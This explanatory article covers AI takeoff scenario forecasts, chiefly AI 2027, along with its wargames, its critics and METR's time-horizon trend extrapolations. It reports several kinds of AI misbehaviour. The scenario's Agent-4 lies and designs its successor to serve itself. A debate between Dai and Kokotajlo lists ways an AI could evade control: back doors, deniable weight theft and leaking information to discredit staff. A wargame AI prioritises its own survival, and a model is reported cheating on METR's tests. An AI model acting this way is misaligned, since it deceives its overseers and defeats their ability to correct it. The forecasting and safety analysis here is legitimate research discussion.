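# AI takeoff scenario forecasts: how they are made, how they were received, and what domain experts contributed

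## What an AI takeoff scenario forecast is

An AI takeoff scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step account of how artificial intelligence (AI) might go from speeding up its own development to far exceeding human ability. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), which the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, put online on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, at first in steps of several months and then month by month, until its AI systems surpass people at every kind of mental work. It gives figures for most of the steps. *AI 2027* was widely read, and its readers reportedly included the US vice-president, JD Vance.

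### Takeoff, timelines and scenarios

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them. A fast takeoff lasts months to a few years. A timeline is a forecast of when a given milestone will arrive, not of how quickly AI will improve afterwards. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2045 and something vastly better six months later, or human-level AI in 2028 followed by decades of gradual improvement. Kokotajlo and colleagues treat the two questions in separate supplements but think the answers are connected. If the early milestones are hard to reach, that is some evidence that the later ones are hard too, so a later arrival should also mean a slower takeoff.

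The word "scenario" comes from an older practice. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, working for the US military at the RAND Corporation, began describing the future in stories written as if by people living in it. Pierre Wack brought the approach to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in 1971. In the version Shell made standard, planners draft seven to nine small scenarios, reduce them to two or three, and ask what issues each one raises for the company. They don't have to believe that any of the scenarios will happen, and they are often wary of assigning probabilities because managers may then prepare only for the most likely one.

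A scenario forecast keeps the story and drops the agnosticism. It is a single dated account that its authors offer as their best guess, with numbers that anyone can check later. "Our goal is predictive accuracy," Kokotajlo and colleagues write in their introduction, and they add that the story is not a recommendation. (The group's 2026 follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a proposal and not a prediction, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) explain in their notes on an interview with Kokotajlo.)

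A bare probability, such as a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2030, is compact, and a forecaster who gives enough of them can be scored, but it doesn't describe how the outcome would happen. A scenario has to specify who builds the system, how many chips they use, what the government knows and how a rival country responds. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true as written, so a fair check has to assess the claims individually. *AI 2027* makes many such claims. For example, it predicted that AI agents in mid-2025 would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks.

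### The year in the title

The authors did not think superhuman AI was more likely than not by the end of 2027, though many readers took the title to mean that. The modal year for an event is the most likely year, while the median year is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The two usually differ for a technology that might come soon but might also take decades, because the probability is concentrated in the near future, with a long tail of later years. The following invented figures illustrate this.

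| Year | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 16% | 44% |
| 2029 | 12% | 56% |
| 2030 | 9% | 65% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 85% |
| Later, or never | 15% | |

The modal year here is 2027 and the median is 2029. A forecaster with these beliefs could honestly call 2027 the most likely year while putting the chance of arrival by the end of that year at 28%.

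The AI Futures Project was in a similar position. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explained in his announcement post, *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), that Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion" (the runaway phase in which AI improves AI) had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still working. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and changing it would have been annoying. Other members of the team, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw perhaps a one in five chance of events moving at least that fast. All this was public on the day of release, but only in a blog post. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's front page saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat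 later.

During 2027, the story's AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. An appendix describes this pace as roughly the authors' median guess, with a pace five times slower or faster also plausible. The story's takeoff speed is therefore near the middle of what its authors expected, while its arrival date is on the early side.

### The milestones

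Kokotajlo and colleagues use a series of milestones to measure how far a takeoff has progressed. Most concern AI research, because they expect that work to feed back into further progress. The table gives their definition of each milestone, its date in the story's main line, and the research speed-up that the AI Futures Project assigns to it in its own summary.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story | Speed-up of AI research |
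|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 4x |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same, for all the mental work in AI research | August 2027 | 25x |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250x |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000x |

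The summary also places a "superhuman remote worker", at 100x, between the two researcher milestones. In later work, the group replaced the superhuman coder with an "automated coder", which it defines slightly differently. Both mark the point when AI can take over coding at a leading AI company.

The last column is the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress in one week with its AIs as it would in a week and a half without them. The multiplier covers only progress from better algorithms. The authors attribute about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power, or "compute". The multiplier accounts for the time that experiments take to run, so a company cannot raise it simply by writing code faster. It is relative to the pace of human research, so if human research would have run into hard limits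 after five to ten years, research at a multiplier of 100 would run into them in about 18 to 37 days.

The two lowest rungs are separate because, in the story, an AI that codes better than anyone has not yet automated AI research. Somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them, an ability termed research taste in the scenario, and the experiments still need chips. A workforce of these AI programmers therefore speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold.

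### Two forerunners

*AI 2027* is the sequel to *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a history of the years 2022 to 2026 that Kokotajlo wrote in advance and published on 6 August 2021. He wrote an account of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that assumption, and continued in the same way for each later year. He argued that most authors start with an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events don't unfold that way. He claimed only that he knew of no alternative that was as detailed and clearly more plausible, and a copy of the essay carries the subtitle *Daniel's median future*. The essay described language models that reason in written steps (chain of thought), heavier use of compute when models answer questions, American controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and a rise in AI-generated propaganda. Kokotajlo has since graded it himself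 for the magazine *Asterisk*, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He had planned to continue the story until it reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc.", but about a year after the essay appeared OpenAI hired him, which limited what he could say in public.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, from June 2024, is closer to an extended argument than to a story. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He starts by counting the tenfold increases in compute and algorithmic efficiency between the language models GPT-2 and GPT-4, and estimating how many more the next few years would bring. He then adds the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can use tools and work on long tasks. Extending the trend, he judges it plausible that by 2027 AI could do the work of an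 AI researcher, and that huge numbers of automated researchers could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. The remaining essays cover what would follow, including a vast build-out of power and data centres, Chinese espionage against poorly guarded AI companies, and a government-run project in the later 2020s. *AI 2027*, which links to his chapter on security, covers much of the same ground as a sequence of events with characters and dates.

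### The plot of *AI 2027*

AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real firm. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind. In late 2025 OpenBrain is building the world's largest data centres and concentrating on AIs that can help with AI research. By early 2026 its new model, Agent-1, is making its algorithmic progress 50% faster. China, short of advanced chips, has about 12% of the world's AI compute. In mid-2026 its leadership commits to the AI race, merges the country's AI research around a company called DeepCent, and begins sending most new chips to one enormous site beside a nuclear power plant. By the end of 2026 the American job market for junior programmers is in turmoil.

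Agent-2 follows in January 2027 and triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. The company keeps the model secret. In February, Chinese intelligence steals its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. The thieves use an insider's administrator credentials to copy the file in 25 fragments from 25 servers in under two hours. The US government retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage, and puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team.

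In March, Agent-3 is the superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which the scenario treats as equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. By June, most of the company's human researchers have nothing useful to add. In July, OpenBrain releases a cheaper version to the public and announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

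Agent-4 arrives in September. It is a better AI researcher than any person, and about 300,000 copies of it make a year of algorithmic progress every week. It is also misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its developers specified. AI 2027 attributes this to training that rewarded success at difficult tasks and could distinguish honesty from the appearance of honesty only for a narrow range of checkable claims. Agent-4 starts designing its successor to serve Agent-4. Monitoring finds signs of this but no proof, and a memo about it leaks to the *New York Times*. In October, with DeepCent two months behind, a joint committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the system. The story branches at this decision, and the committee votes 6–4 in each branch.

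In the "race" ending it votes to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027 and makes itself indispensable to officials and the military. During 2028 the United States and China, each advised by its own AI, rapidly build robot factories for an arms race. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace under which a successor they design together replaces them both. People believe the successor serves humanity, but it serves the goals of the two AIs. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion.

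In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 at first but locks the shared memory that its copies used to coordinate. The company also brings in outside safety researchers, who establish that Agent-4 has been lying, and then shuts it down. The researchers replace it with weaker models that reason in readable English, so people can spot bad intentions and correct the training. The president transfers rival American companies' compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. An aligned superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and bargains with its misaligned Chinese counterpart, which betrays its own government in exchange for resources in space. Prosperity follows, but a small committee of executives and officials controls the superintelligence.

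The two endings differ as forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the race ending, which seemed to them the most plausible, and then looked for the most likely path from the same branching point in which humans stay in control. They are also less confident about later parts of the story. Up to the end of 2026 they mostly extended straight-line trends, but from 2027 they had to guess how much AI would change those trends. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Both endings and nearly all the geopolitics come after that date.

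### The authors and their ingredients

Five people signed the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on governance and scenario planning at OpenAI until 2024, when he left and called for more openness from AI companies. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, has also researched how to make AI models robust to hostile inputs. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, after working on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Romeo Dean, who specialises in AI chips, was finishing a master's degree in computer science at Harvard. These four wrote the content, and Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, volunteered to rewrite it in a livelier style.

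Kokotajlo and colleagues say they based their guesses on trend extrapolation, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and previous forecasting successes. The trends are in compute, algorithms and test scores. The wargames were about 25 tabletop exercises in which participants played companies, governments and AIs to see where events would lead. Over 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. Of the five authors, only Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI. The cited forecasting successes are mainly his 2021 essay and Lifland's ranking.

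## How the story is drafted and tested in role-play

Kokotajlo and colleagues used tabletop exercises both to write *AI 2027* and to check it. They wrote the scenario in chronological order, as Kokotajlo had written his 2021 essay, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and repeated the process.

Kokotajlo described the routine to the journalist Jasmine Sun in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. When the writers got to the stranger parts of 2027, they would pause, play several wargames, and draw on them for ideas about how to continue. They considered turning one of the games directly into the scenario, but wrote their own and borrowed from the games. In December 2024 they wrote the draft that became the published text. Kokotajlo estimated that the work took five people more than half a year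 full-time, compared with about two months at half-time for his 2021 essay.

This method depends on the writer's sense of what comes next, which can be weak. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo admitted that at numerous points he had kept a step that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of a better one and needed to move on. The team had similar trouble predicting politics in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo recalled to Sun that an earlier draft had California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, becoming law, which didn't happen. The team avoided predicting the 2024 presidential election by publishing after it. For the 2028 election, they asked people in Washington, found that none of them knew who would win, and chose JD Vance as the winner.

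The writers added the hopeful ending because they also wanted to show things going better, and they worked through several versions. It is partly the kind of story Kokotajlo had criticised in 2021, in which the writer chooses the ending first.

Scott Alexander joined last. While the others worked through reviewers' comments and built the website, he rewrote the text several times to make it more readable. "We took what we thought would happen and tried to make it engaging," Lifland said in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* column. The columnist worried that a dramatic story can crowd out duller outcomes, such as one in which AI mostly behaves well and causes little trouble. If Kokotajlo's account is right, Alexander's rewriting didn't crowd them out, because the team had already settled the events. The writers would have had to choose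 a duller outcome earlier, when they were deciding each next step.

### The tabletop exercise

The exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 players. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists, according to the AI Futures Project. The story opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the model's weights and is running its own copy. The organisers start there because they doubt that any government will intervene in a major way before someone automates research engineering, or that an AI company's security will soon be good enough to keep China out. After that point, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves.

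Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI in one session and wrote about it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people sat around a conference table, including one playing the US president, one playing the president's chief of staff, and one representing the whole AI safety community. A facilitator from the AI 2027 team ran the game in half-hour rounds, each covering a few months. Adler first rolled dice to set his character's values, and the roll went badly for humanity. His AI wasn't evil, but he had to put its survival ahead of doing right by humans if the two conflicted. The players then pursued their characters' goals while the AI became more capable at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*.

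Most games end with the development of superintelligence. Sometimes governments are inattentive and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI follows human intentions in some games and is misaligned in others. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a third world war.

The organisers have published three different counts of these games. The count is approximately 25 on the scenario's front page, which is dated 3 April 2025 but has been edited since. On their undated About page, it is "more than a dozen" in one place and over 30 in another. The first two counts are compatible, and both refer to games that informed the scenario. The third probably includes later sessions.

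Kokotajlo's favourite example of what the games contributed is a lie detector. In one session, the players asked their very capable AIs to build a polygraph that worked. The United States and China could then police a treaty by questioning each other's leaders every day about violations. The president also began testing people for loyalty, found that some had been pretending, and set off a crisis with a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team hadn't been thinking about lie detectors until then.

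### Why the whole story is improbable

Kokotajlo also told Sun that the probability of literally this scenario happening is "extremely small". A detailed scenario is unlikely because the probabilities of its steps multiply. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. With twenty steps it is about 1%. The story might still be more likely than any other equally detailed story.

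Choosing the likeliest step each time doesn't even guarantee the likeliest overall history. As an invented example, suppose there is a 60% chance that the government leaves AI companies alone next year and a 40% chance that it takes them over. If it leaves them alone, the likeliest outcome for the following year has a 40% chance. If it takes them over, the likeliest outcome has a 90% chance. A writer who picks the likeliest step each year will choose the hands-off path, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. The likeliest path through a takeover has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%.

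Always following the likelier branch also tends to produce early dates. A few weeks after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave an example with three shocks that could slow AI down: a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. A writer using this method would leave out all three, because each is less likely than not. But if the shocks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so there is a 66% chance that at least one will happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite shocks like these as part of the reason their median dates were later than their modal ones.

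The 66% figure assumes that the shocks are independent, which is doubtful. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there would probably crash the market too. If a war caused a crash 80% of the time, while the overall chance of a crash stayed at 30%, the chance of at least one shock would fall to about 55%. If all three shocks always occurred together, it would be 30%. The original claim was only that at least one shock was more likely than not, which holds if the shocks are fairly correlated but not if the correlation is extreme.

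Readers often make the opposite mistake. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that added detail can make a story seem more probable, though it can never make it so. In one experiment, they asked a group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that its diplomatic relations with the United States would then break down. They asked another group only about the breakdown in relations, whatever the cause. The first group gave the higher probability, presumably because the invasion made the breakdown easier to picture.

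The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges that writers, too, may overestimate the likelihood of a scenario they have worked out in detail, because it is easier to imagine than the ones they never wrote. A narrative also doesn't show readers which parts its writers are confident about. The paper notes that it would be awkward to write in the middle of a story that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability". The group put that kind of information in footnotes and supplements to *AI 2027*, so readers who don't open them miss it.

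### What the detail is good for

The authors accept these drawbacks partly because they learn from the writing. In 2021, writing year by year forced Kokotajlo to ask what would happen once many people were questioning chatbots about their feelings and opinions. He guessed that companies would train the chatbots to give dull official answers and that users would then demand more personality. While writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, he realised that companies a few months behind the leader would suddenly have a reason to call for safety regulation.

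When the AI Futures Project was drafting its follow-up scenario about what the US government should do, the writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. They then noticed that much of the technology for verifying such an agreement didn't exist, so they added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it. They could easily have missed this gap in a one-line proposal for a pause.

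Lifland had already tried to teach the technique. In *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, he and his co-organisers describe an event where participants wrote a five-stage scenario from the present to superintelligence, then discussed and revised it in groups of three. They asked each other, for example, how their timelines would change if they saw a colleague's scenario come true up to a given stage. Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback survey thought the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. This is evidence that people find the exercise clarifying, but it doesn't show whether their forecasts improved.

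Detail also makes it possible to hold the authors accountable for their predictions. Jan Kulveit, for example, has bet them $800 against their $100 that *AI 2027* will be judged less accurate than the 2021 essay in April 2028.

Specific events can also fail to make sense. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, thought he had found one in the slowdown ending. He asked why Agent-4 lets OpenBrain lock its copies' shared memory, when Agent-4 knows the techniques for detecting misalignment and its cybersecurity work could let it read staff discussions about having caught it.

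Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He had already considered it and left the story unchanged because he saw several ways it could make sense. Agent-4 might be excellent at AI research but not at corporate politics. The committee might make its decision where Agent-4 could not observe it, and act before the system could react. Trying to escape while people were still gathering evidence would have been extremely risky. Readers who think Agent-4 could have talked its way out can treat the objection as a reason to find the slowdown ending less plausible, since Agent-4 does talk its way out in the race ending.

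Dai replied that doing nothing was risky for Agent-4 too, and that it had quieter options. It could have planted a back door in the company's network, let a competitor steal its weights in a way it could deny, or leaked damaging information about the more cautious employees and committee members. He also doubted that anyone could plan, code and test the memory lock without alerting the system responsible for security. Kokotajlo agreed that the quieter strategies were plausible but questioned whether they were low-risk. He added that none of them had come up in the wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination, and told Dai this was the best objection the team had received so far.

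The exchange partly supports the case for detail, since Dai would have had much less to question if *AI 2027* had said only that the company regained control. But the gaps he found are harder to close, and Kokotajlo's answers mostly describe ways for Agent-4 to be weaker or unluckier than readers might expect. Max Harms is harsher in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He considers the race ending the only realistic path and sees "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown. Critics thus find the story least believable where its writers aimed at a chosen result.

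### Rival scenarios

More scenarios would make readers less likely to treat one path as the only possible future. The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 to anyone who wrote a high-quality alternative, along with $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast. It named three existing scenarios that would have met its standard, including *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* and *AI and Leviathan*. David Abecassis, who had given the team ideas and feedback early on, also wrote an alternate branch. Kokotajlo told Sun that about 15 people had entered the contest and that most of the entries were very poor.

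*AI 2027* prompted at least one alternative scenario that its authors discussed at some length. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a writer using the name Yitz accepts most of the technical assumptions but changes the politics. A stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protest slow the growth of computing power and delay the intelligence explosion until the next decade. Yitz offers this to people who think the original scenario is inevitable, as a semi-plausible future rather than the most likely one.

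Kokotajlo and colleagues introduced their three shocks, each with a 30% chance, in reply to this story. They agreed that the story could happen, but noted that Yitz had made all three shocks happen at once. If the shocks were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. Yitz's alternative therefore has the same weakness as the original. But its main conclusion is more likely to hold than its plot, since one severe shock might be enough to cause a long delay.

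Lunt disagrees more fundamentally in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, calling the forecasts "way off". The post begins with Alexander's remark that the team wanted to be concrete enough for people to say the scenario was totally wrong and write their own. Lunt does so, reasoning that gloating in December 2027 wouldn't count without an earlier public prediction.

### What the games can and can't test

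Yitz's story tests the politics of *AI 2027* but keeps its technology unchanged, and the tabletop exercise does much the same. Each session starts with a superhuman coder and a stolen copy of it, and AI then improves at the scenario's pace. The games can suggest how people might behave during a fast takeoff, but they aren't evidence that one is likely, because the organisers chose the schedule. The results also can't show how likely misalignment is, because dice decide the AI's values.

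Role-play is better than writing alone at exposing plans that rely on somebody ignoring their own interests. For example, someone playing a government under a treaty has a reason to look for ways to cheat, which a lone author may forget to consider. The AI Futures Project makes this argument for its game, saying that because each player follows the incentives of an assigned role, the resulting stories are roughly in equilibrium, meaning that nobody has passed up an obviously better move. The group acknowledges that real actors sometimes do pass up such moves, through ignorance or a failure to coordinate.

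The argument is weakest for the most important role. Adler noted that his plans were probably all worse than the ones a real superintelligence would come up with. Human players can show that a move is available to Agent-4, but their failure to find one is weak evidence that a much more capable system would miss it too, so it is not very reassuring that no player had tried Dai's strategies.

The human roles have a milder version of the problem. An American who plays China acts on an American's idea of what Beijing would do, and people who spend an afternoon on this game probably take its premises more seriously than most. If all the players expect China to race, China will race in game after game, and they will learn little from the thirtieth game that they didn't learn from the first.

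Changing the instructions can change the result. One participant played two later variants of the game. In the first, the US government was unusually competent and alarmed about AI, and the humans won easily by negotiating a pause. In the second, China was the competent and alarmed power. It had less computing power and international influence to bargain with, and the AIs won easily. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, so a different player might have done better. Two games are too few to draw conclusions about diplomacy, but the different outcomes are a reason to vary the assumptions between games.

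Other researchers have been running games about advanced AI for years. Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025) study one called *Intelligence Rising*, in which players represent competing states and AI developers. Avin (2024) considers high-quality role-play an important way to explore the future of AI, but wants it to be "realistic, integrative, and data-driven".

Choosing different players and source material can reduce the problem of shared assumptions. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. The organisers based the exercises on the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, rather than on one team's forecast.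 Senior officials are likely to know more than most players about how a cabinet would respond. But the sessions were meant to help the officials engage with the risks, so they don't test anyone's forecast dates either.

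## Extrapolating trends to date the automation of coding

Every tabletop exercise begins after a company has built a superhuman coder, so it can't show when that might happen. To estimate the date, the AI Futures Project extended a trend in the length of tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Critics of the project's dates have mostly objected to how it extended the trend, and less to the measurements.

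### How METR measures a time horizon

A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work unattended. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trades run 30 times faster.

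The team had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, for a total of 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves. They then ran each AI model about eight times on each task and fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to its successes and failures:

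p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of β. If a model has a one-hour horizon and β is 0.86, its chance of success is about 80% on a 12-minute task and about 20% on a five-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon, a ratio typical of the models that Kwa and colleagues tested.

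Finally, they plotted each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fitted a straight line, which on that scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in early 2025, doubling about every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. The researchers were more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together.

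### How fast the horizon is growing

Newer models have improved faster than the long-run trend. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones, and reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later put the doubling time at about four months. Going from 16 hours to 2,048 hours, or about one work-year, takes seven doublings, which would take about 20 months at METR's rate and about 28 months at the slower one.

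| Estimate | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 2,048 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 48 months |
| Later readings | About 4 months | 28 months |
| Since 2024, as of January 2026 | 89 days | 20 months |

Sixteen hours is also roughly where METR's measurements stop being reliable. METR warned in May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, that its tasks could not support longer measurements. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If a model solves nearly all the tasks, its horizon is beyond the range they cover, and the estimate depends on a handful of them.

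The uncertainty was already large for slightly weaker models. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. Its estimated horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR trusted neither figure. This makes it hard to tell from the chart alone whether growth sped up during 2026.

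Even with better data, extending the trend requires a separate judgement. Kwa and colleagues estimated that a model would reach a time horizon of one work-month (167 hours) in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. If growth continued at its 2024–2025 rate, the date could be 2027 or even late 2026. They warned that the 80% interval reflected noise in the data, while most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and differences between test tasks and real work.

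### The two methods in the timelines supplement

The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* answers the complaint that the team relies on straight lines by calling them "a great place for a forecast to start". The team's main attempt to go further is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027* that estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder. A company meets the definition if it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

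Nikola Jurkovic, then a Harvard student and part-time intern at METR, was also one of METR's co-authors on the time-horizon paper. He and Lifland used two methods and made separate estimates for each. (The forecasting company FutureSearch also contributed estimates, which were later than theirs.)

The simpler method, time-horizon extension, starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. The forecasters then choose the horizon a superhuman coder would need, how fast the horizon doubles, and whether the doublings get shorter. They add about four months for making the system faster and cheaper, and subtract about one because companies have better models internally than they have released. A program repeatedly draws a value from the range for each input and calculates a date.

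Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed most about the required horizon. Lifland thought AI that could reliably do six-month coding projects in a real company would be enough. He set the requirement on METR's scale at 10 work-years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects, and the people METR timed were not the world's best and didn't know the codebases. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months. He noted that METR's human testers themselves had a horizon of only about 90 minutes when graded the same way, so AI might overtake people at many coding tasks much earlier.

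Lifland and Jurkovic both used a median doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between the long-run trend and the faster recent ones. At that constant rate, Lifland's requirement would be met after 16.3 doublings, or 73 months, in 2031, and Jurkovic's after 10 doublings, or 45 months, at the end of 2028. Their median forecasts from this method were both earlier, in 2027, because they gave a 40–45% probability to doublings becoming shorter and assumed that AI would speed up AI research before the superhuman coder arrived.

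Lifland put more weight on the second method, benchmarks-and-gaps. It first estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems. Lifland and Jurkovic set this level at a score of 1.5; at the time, the best AI system scored about 0.6. They then list what a system at that level would still lack and estimate how long each gap would take to close. The table gives their median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

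| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Doing tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 |
| Handling large codebases | 3 | 3 |
| Working without tests and detailed instructions | 6 | 3 |
| Managing several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Specialising in an AI company's own work | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 |

The individual ranges are wide, with Lifland's 80% range for working without tests and detailed instructions running from 0.8 to 45 months. Lifland and Jurkovic had useful data on time horizons and falling costs, but estimated most of the other gaps much less rigorously. As in the first method, the program shortens the total to account for AI's help with the research.

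The next table shows the median year each method gave for a superhuman coder, with 80% ranges in brackets. It includes Lifland's revision of May 2025, made after the first criticisms. The last row is the forecasters' overall judgement, which also accounts for factors outside the models, such as politics and the economy.

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension, April 2025 | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) |
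| Time-horizon extension, May 2025 | 2029 (2026–2052) | – |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, May 2025 | 2030 (2026–2095) | – |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) |

### When each doubling is shorter than the last

A quantity grows exponentially if it doubles at regular intervals, and superexponentially if those intervals get shorter. Many curves are superexponential. In the supplement's curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

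Take the earlier example of going from 16 to 2,048 hours, with a first doubling that takes four months. The second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and so on. The time for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

time = 4 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 = 40 × (1 − 0.9^n)

If each doubling is shorter than the last, seven doublings take about 21 months, compared with 28 if the doubling time stays at its initial length. METR's 89-day figure, held constant, gives nearly the same result as the shortening curve, so over seven doublings the choice of doubling time matters about as much as the shape of the curve. The next seven doublings would take another 20 months at a constant 89 days, but only 10 months on the shortening curve.

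As n increases, 0.9^n approaches zero, so the total time approaches 40 months but never passes it. The curve fits infinitely many doublings into those 40 months, and the horizon becomes infinite at the end of them. If h₀ is the starting horizon and t is the number of months since the start, the horizon is

h = h₀ × (1 − t/40)^(−6.58)

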